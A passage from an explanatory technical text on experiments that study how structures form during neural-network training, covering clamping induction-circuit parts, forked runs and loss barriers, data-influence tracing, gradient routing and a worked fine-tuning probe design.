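Chen and colleagues varied when the penalty ended. Models under the penalty improved suddenly at around step 6,000, which they attribute to an alternative strategy. If they lifted the penalty well before then, syntactic attention still appeared, and it appeared sooner. If they kept the penalty on past that point, the usual jump in syntactic attention never came. Lifting it in the middle of the sudden improvement produced the worst models. The two strategies therefore seem to compete, and the one that develops first can prevent the other from developing.

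### Clamping part of a circuit

A penalty changes a structure indirectly, through the loss. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct method called clamping, which overwrites chosen activations with preset values every time the network processes a training example. The gradient trains everything else. Researchers can then give a network one working part of a circuit from the first step and watch how it learns the other parts.

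The networks had two layers of attention and no MLPs. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, followed by a third image of the same character as one of the first two, and the network had to give the matching label. It first learned to choose between the two labels at random, stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, and then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

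Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into three parts. The first layer copies information about each image to the position of its label, the second layer matches the final image against that information, and the second layer then copies the correct label to the output. They clamped these parts in different combinations.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
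|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | A plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | A short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential fall |

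The plateau largely disappears when only one part is left to learn. Singh and colleagues explain this with a toy model in which the circuit's strength is a product $abc$. Much like in the two-layer linear network, each factor's gradient contains the other factors. If the target is 1, gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate of $bc(1-abc)$. This rate is about 0.01 when all three factors are at 0.1, but 0.9, about 90 times as fast, when $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others are in place, and then they all improve together.

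Barez and colleagues explain the sharp change as the combined effect of many heads that each change gradually, but Singh and colleagues attribute it to the interaction between the three parts. When they trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, so that there were no effects to add up across heads, the sharp change still occurred.

The extra heads seem to speed up learning, since the single-head networks reached the same performance later. They also add redundancy to the finished network. The strongest head alone scored about 98%, but deleting it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

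Clamping can also show which part of the computation a change in the data affects. More image classes delayed the transition in the overall loss, and so did more labels. When Singh and colleagues used clamping to isolate the parts, they found that more classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the reverse.

The results show what the rest of a network can learn when one component is perfect from the start. In an ordinary run, each part learns while the others are still half-formed, so a clamped run doesn't reproduce the order in which the parts normally develop. The networks were also small and trained on an artificial task. The smeared-key experiment on induction heads, which changed the architecture instead of the activations, provides some evidence from models trained on ordinary text.

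### Forked runs and the loss barrier

Both of those interventions started at the beginning of training. In a forked run, a researcher makes two or more copies of one checkpoint and continues training them with a single difference, so the copies have the same history up to the fork.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to find out when the random order of the data stops affecting where training ends up. They trained two copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. They then tested networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two results, $W_1$ and $W_2$. If $E(W)$ is the error rate, the height of the barrier between them is

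$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) \;-\; \frac{E(W_1)+E(W_2)}{2}.$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected if this is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues allowed up to two percentage points.

When they forked standard image classifiers at step 0, the error at points between the two trained copies usually rose to the level of guessing. Copies forked later stayed connected. The change came 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% of the way through for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To check whether late forks stayed connected only because the copies had less time to drift apart, they restarted the learning-rate schedule after the fork and gave the copies a full-length run. This made no difference in the two smaller networks they tested.

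A barrier between two copies of a network shows that averaging their weights breaks the network, but the copies may still compute the same function. For example, a tiny network with two hidden neurons can compute $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. The first neuron has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the neurons leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes them all zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Butterfly Effect* by reordering the neurons of one ResNet-20 copy to match the other as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink, so the copies probably did differ in function. The absence of a barrier doesn't show that two networks are the same internally, because networks without one still had somewhat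 different representations.

Kwok and colleagues also removed all randomness after the fork, so both copies saw the same data in the same order and differed only by one small change to the weights of one copy. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two runs into separate basins. The same kinds of disturbance had much less effect once training was just 0.5% complete.

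This sensitivity matters for every experiment that varies a single factor between runs. If a researcher forks a run, removes some training examples from one copy and finds a different circuit at the end, the missing examples may have been relevant, or removing them may only have perturbed the run as any other small change would have. To distinguish these cases, researchers can make several forks under each condition and compare the difference between conditions with the spread within them.

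### Forks during fine-tuning

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always help. They fine-tuned versions of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks about whether one text follows from another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. In some cases, OLMo models fine-tuned on the mathematics problems of GSM8K also became less stable with longer pretraining. They speculate that BERT may have overfitted its pretraining data.

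They also found that in fine-tuned language models, unlike in small image classifiers, the distance between two sets of weights predicted the barrier between them poorly or not at all. A small distance therefore isn't evidence that two fine-tuning runs reached the same solution.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) showed that such differences can affect behaviour. It is the source of the clusters of text classifiers in Saphra's essay. All the runs started from the same BERT, and only the data order and the starting weights of the new output layer varied. On MultiNLI, the finished models fell into two basins with barriers between them. Models in one basin tended to treat sentences as unordered collections of words, so they could accept "the dog was scared by the cat" as following from "the dog scared the cat", while models in the other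 were more sensitive to syntax. A model's basin was a far better predictor of how it would generalise than the sharpness of the loss around it.

An analysis of one fine-tuned model might therefore describe only one of the strategies that the same recipe can produce.

### Damaging the data early or late

In another kind of experiment, researchers apply the same temporary disturbance at different points in a run. Barez and colleagues cite Achille and colleagues, who found that degrading the data early in training caused permanent deficits, while doing so later did not. The early stretch is called a critical period, by analogy with animal development. The penalties on class-selective neurons and on syntactic attention fit the same pattern, since their effects also depended on when they were applied.

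Changing when the bad data appear changes the remaining training time and the learning rate, as well as the state of the network. In a run of 10,000 steps with bad data for 1,000 of them, the network has 9,000 clean steps in which to recover if the bad data come first, but at most 5,000 if they come halfway through. A lasting deficit from early damage is therefore more surprising. But the learning rate usually declines during training, so the weights change faster during early damage than during the recovery. The critical period might therefore result from the learning-rate schedule rather than from the network itself.

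A researcher could test this by restarting the learning-rate schedule when the clean data return, as Frankle and colleagues did after their forks. Chen and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that models trained under the penalty for longer had less time left for normal training. They compared each model 50,000 steps after lifting its penalty and found the same pattern.

### What repeating a run can establish

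Changing only the random seed tests whether a result comes from the training recipe or is particular to one run. PolyPythias (van der Wal et al., 2025) did this and found that abilities usually emerge at similar stages across seeds.

An experiment with only a few seeds can miss rare training paths. If one run in ten takes an unusual path, five runs will miss it 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Biderman and colleagues also note that researchers who average over seeds assume, often without saying so, that the differences between them are noise.

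In pretraining, the random seed usually sets the initial weights and the data order. In fine-tuning, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the seed controls only the data order and any newly added weights, such as a classifier or the matrix $A$ in LoRA. If ten fine-tuning runs with different seeds all develop a structure in layer 12, the agreement may come from the one pretraining run they share. Testing that requires several pretrained models that differ only in their seeds.

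### Tracing influence through the run

Instead of changing the whole dataset, a researcher can ask how much a single example contributed, and when. A gradient step on example $z$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by approximately the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these amounts over saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(\theta_k;z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_k;z').$$

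Here $\theta_k$ are the weights at checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate there. A positive total means that training on $z$ helped with $z'$. Barez and colleagues point out that looking at each checkpoint's term separately shows when the influence was greatest. The total can hide this. For example, terms of 3, 1 and −4 at three checkpoints add up to zero, although the example first helped and then did harm.

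In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found reversals of this kind. They used a two-layer linear network and a dataset of living things and their properties, like the one Saxe and colleagues used to study the progression from broad to fine categories. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Once it moved on to separating mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn.

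Lee and colleagues measured influence by sampling many sets of weights around a checkpoint and calculating whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. This also explains why influence can peak at a transition. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the sampled weights still uses the old solution and the rest uses the new one. The covariance of the two losses then includes the term

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

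where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in average loss between the two solutions for each example. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the sample is evenly split and 0.09 when it is split 90 to 10. The peak is highest for examples on which the old and new solutions disagree most, so it could help identify what a transition is about.

These measurements are estimates, so Lee and colleagues checked them by retraining the small network without the example. Its effect on the other examples followed a similar course. They also left out examples only during short windows, which changed the loss most when the window coincided with the predicted peak. They report that in language models, the influence of individual tokens, such as delimiters and parts of repeated sequences, also changed suddenly around known stages of training. Retraining provides more convincing evidence, but it is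 practical mainly for small models because each test requires another run.

### Choosing where a structure forms

The experiments so far prevent, supply or disturb a structure. Researchers can also decide in advance where it should form. In gradient routing, a method from 2024, they specify which weights each kind of training example may change:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\; m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t;x).$$

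The mask $m(x)$ is zero for every weight that example $x$ may not change, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. If examples about a hazardous subject can change only one region of the network, the computation for that subject should develop there. Barez and colleagues say that this lets developers switch off the region later with less damage to everything else, though it doesn't make a model safer by itself.

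Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, left the assignment of examples open. They divided the neurons in a layer of an image classifier into modules, and for each image they kept only the module with the strongest activation. The gradient of the classification loss then changes only that module within the layer. Left alone, this process can collapse, because a module that is slightly more responsive at first receives more images, learns more from them and becomes more responsive still. To prevent this, they converted the strengths of the modules' activations into probabilities $q(x)$ and added the loss

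$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(q(x_i)\big) - H(\bar q),$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $\bar q$ is their average $q$, and $H$ is entropy, which is zero for a certain choice and largest for an even one. With four modules, this loss is zero if every image goes to the same module, and also if every image is split evenly between all four. It reaches its minimum, $-\ln 4$ or about −1.39, when each image goes firmly to one module and the modules share the images equally.

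The formula contains no class labels, but the modules still specialised in recognisable categories, such as dogs or vehicles. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, classes from the same broad category went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. When all the modules stayed active during training, they still specialised, but a single module couldn't do the task without the others.

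In both methods, the gradient makes every change to the weights, but the designer strongly influences the result. With gradient routing, the designer chooses the location and the subject matter. With competing modules, the designer chooses the number of modules and their boundaries, and the data influence what each module does. So when a structure is confined to one part of a model, the training method may have determined its location, even if the model had to learn everything the structure does.

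### A worked design for fine-tuning

Suppose a researcher wants to know when fine-tuning makes a 16-layer language model represent whether one sentence follows from another, and how much of that representation comes from fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, the researcher refits a probe that reads the yes-or-no answer from the last layer, and measures its accuracy. A probe on layer 8 would be a poor choice, because that layer's output could not change if the first eight layers were frozen.

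The run lasts 2,000 steps. The researcher saves every step up to 50, every tenth step up to 200, and every hundredth after that, which gives 84 checkpoints including step 0. These checkpoints would capture changes within the first ten steps, which Nghiem and colleagues could not see. Each condition in the table uses five seeds.

| Condition | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Nothing | How much the date varies between seeds |
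| Shuffled labels | The answers move to the wrong sentence pairs | Whether the change needs correct answers, or only the format and the updates |
| Random start | The starting weights are untrained | What pretraining contributes |
| Lower half frozen | Only layers 9 to 16 can change | Whether the lower layers have to change |
| Upper half frozen | Only layers 1 to 8 can change | Whether the upper layers have to change |

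The researcher should fix the rule for onset before looking at any of these runs. Otherwise it would be easy to try several layers and thresholds and report whichever gave the most striking date. For example, onset could be the first checkpoint at which the probe's accuracy is at least three points above its value at step 0 and stays there for the next three checkpoints. With 2,000 test questions and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 0.9 points, so three points is a reasonable margin. Each seed gets its own onset date, and a run that never meets the rule counts as having no onset.

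The runs with frozen layers show whether the model can learn the task without changing those layers. They don't show whether the layers contribute to learning when they are free to change. Swapping layers between the starting and fine-tuned models would help answer that.

If the standard runs reach onset at around step 120, forking a run at step 100 gives a closer test of the cause. Five copies continue with correct labels and five with shuffled labels. All ten have the same training up to step 100, so if the probe improves only in the copies with correct labels, and by much more than copies within either group differ from one another, the correct labels after step 100 caused the improvement.

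The comparison of starting points is harder to interpret. Here are some invented accuracies for the probe:

| Starting weights | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Pretrained | 80 | 95 | 15 |

The random-weights control is the row for random weights before fine-tuning, and it differs from the finished model by 35 points. Fine-tuning's share of this total depends on which contribution we count first, even though the four numbers are the same. If we count the pretrained start first, it contributes 20 points and fine-tuning contributes 15, or 43%. If we count fine-tuning first, it contributes 10 points, or 29%, and the pretrained start contributes 25.

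They differ because the two factors interact. Pretraining alone adds 20 points and fine-tuning alone adds 10, which together would bring the score to 90. The remaining 5 points appear only when the model has both, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Splitting them evenly would give fine-tuning 12.5 points, but that split is a convention, and the experiment didn't measure it.

The gradient's share also can't be given as a single number, because gradient updates during pretraining built most of the difference between the two starting points. The shuffled-label runs can still help break down the 15 points gained in fine-tuning. If the pretrained model reached 84 with shuffled labels (another invented score), only 11 of the 15 points would depend on correct labels.
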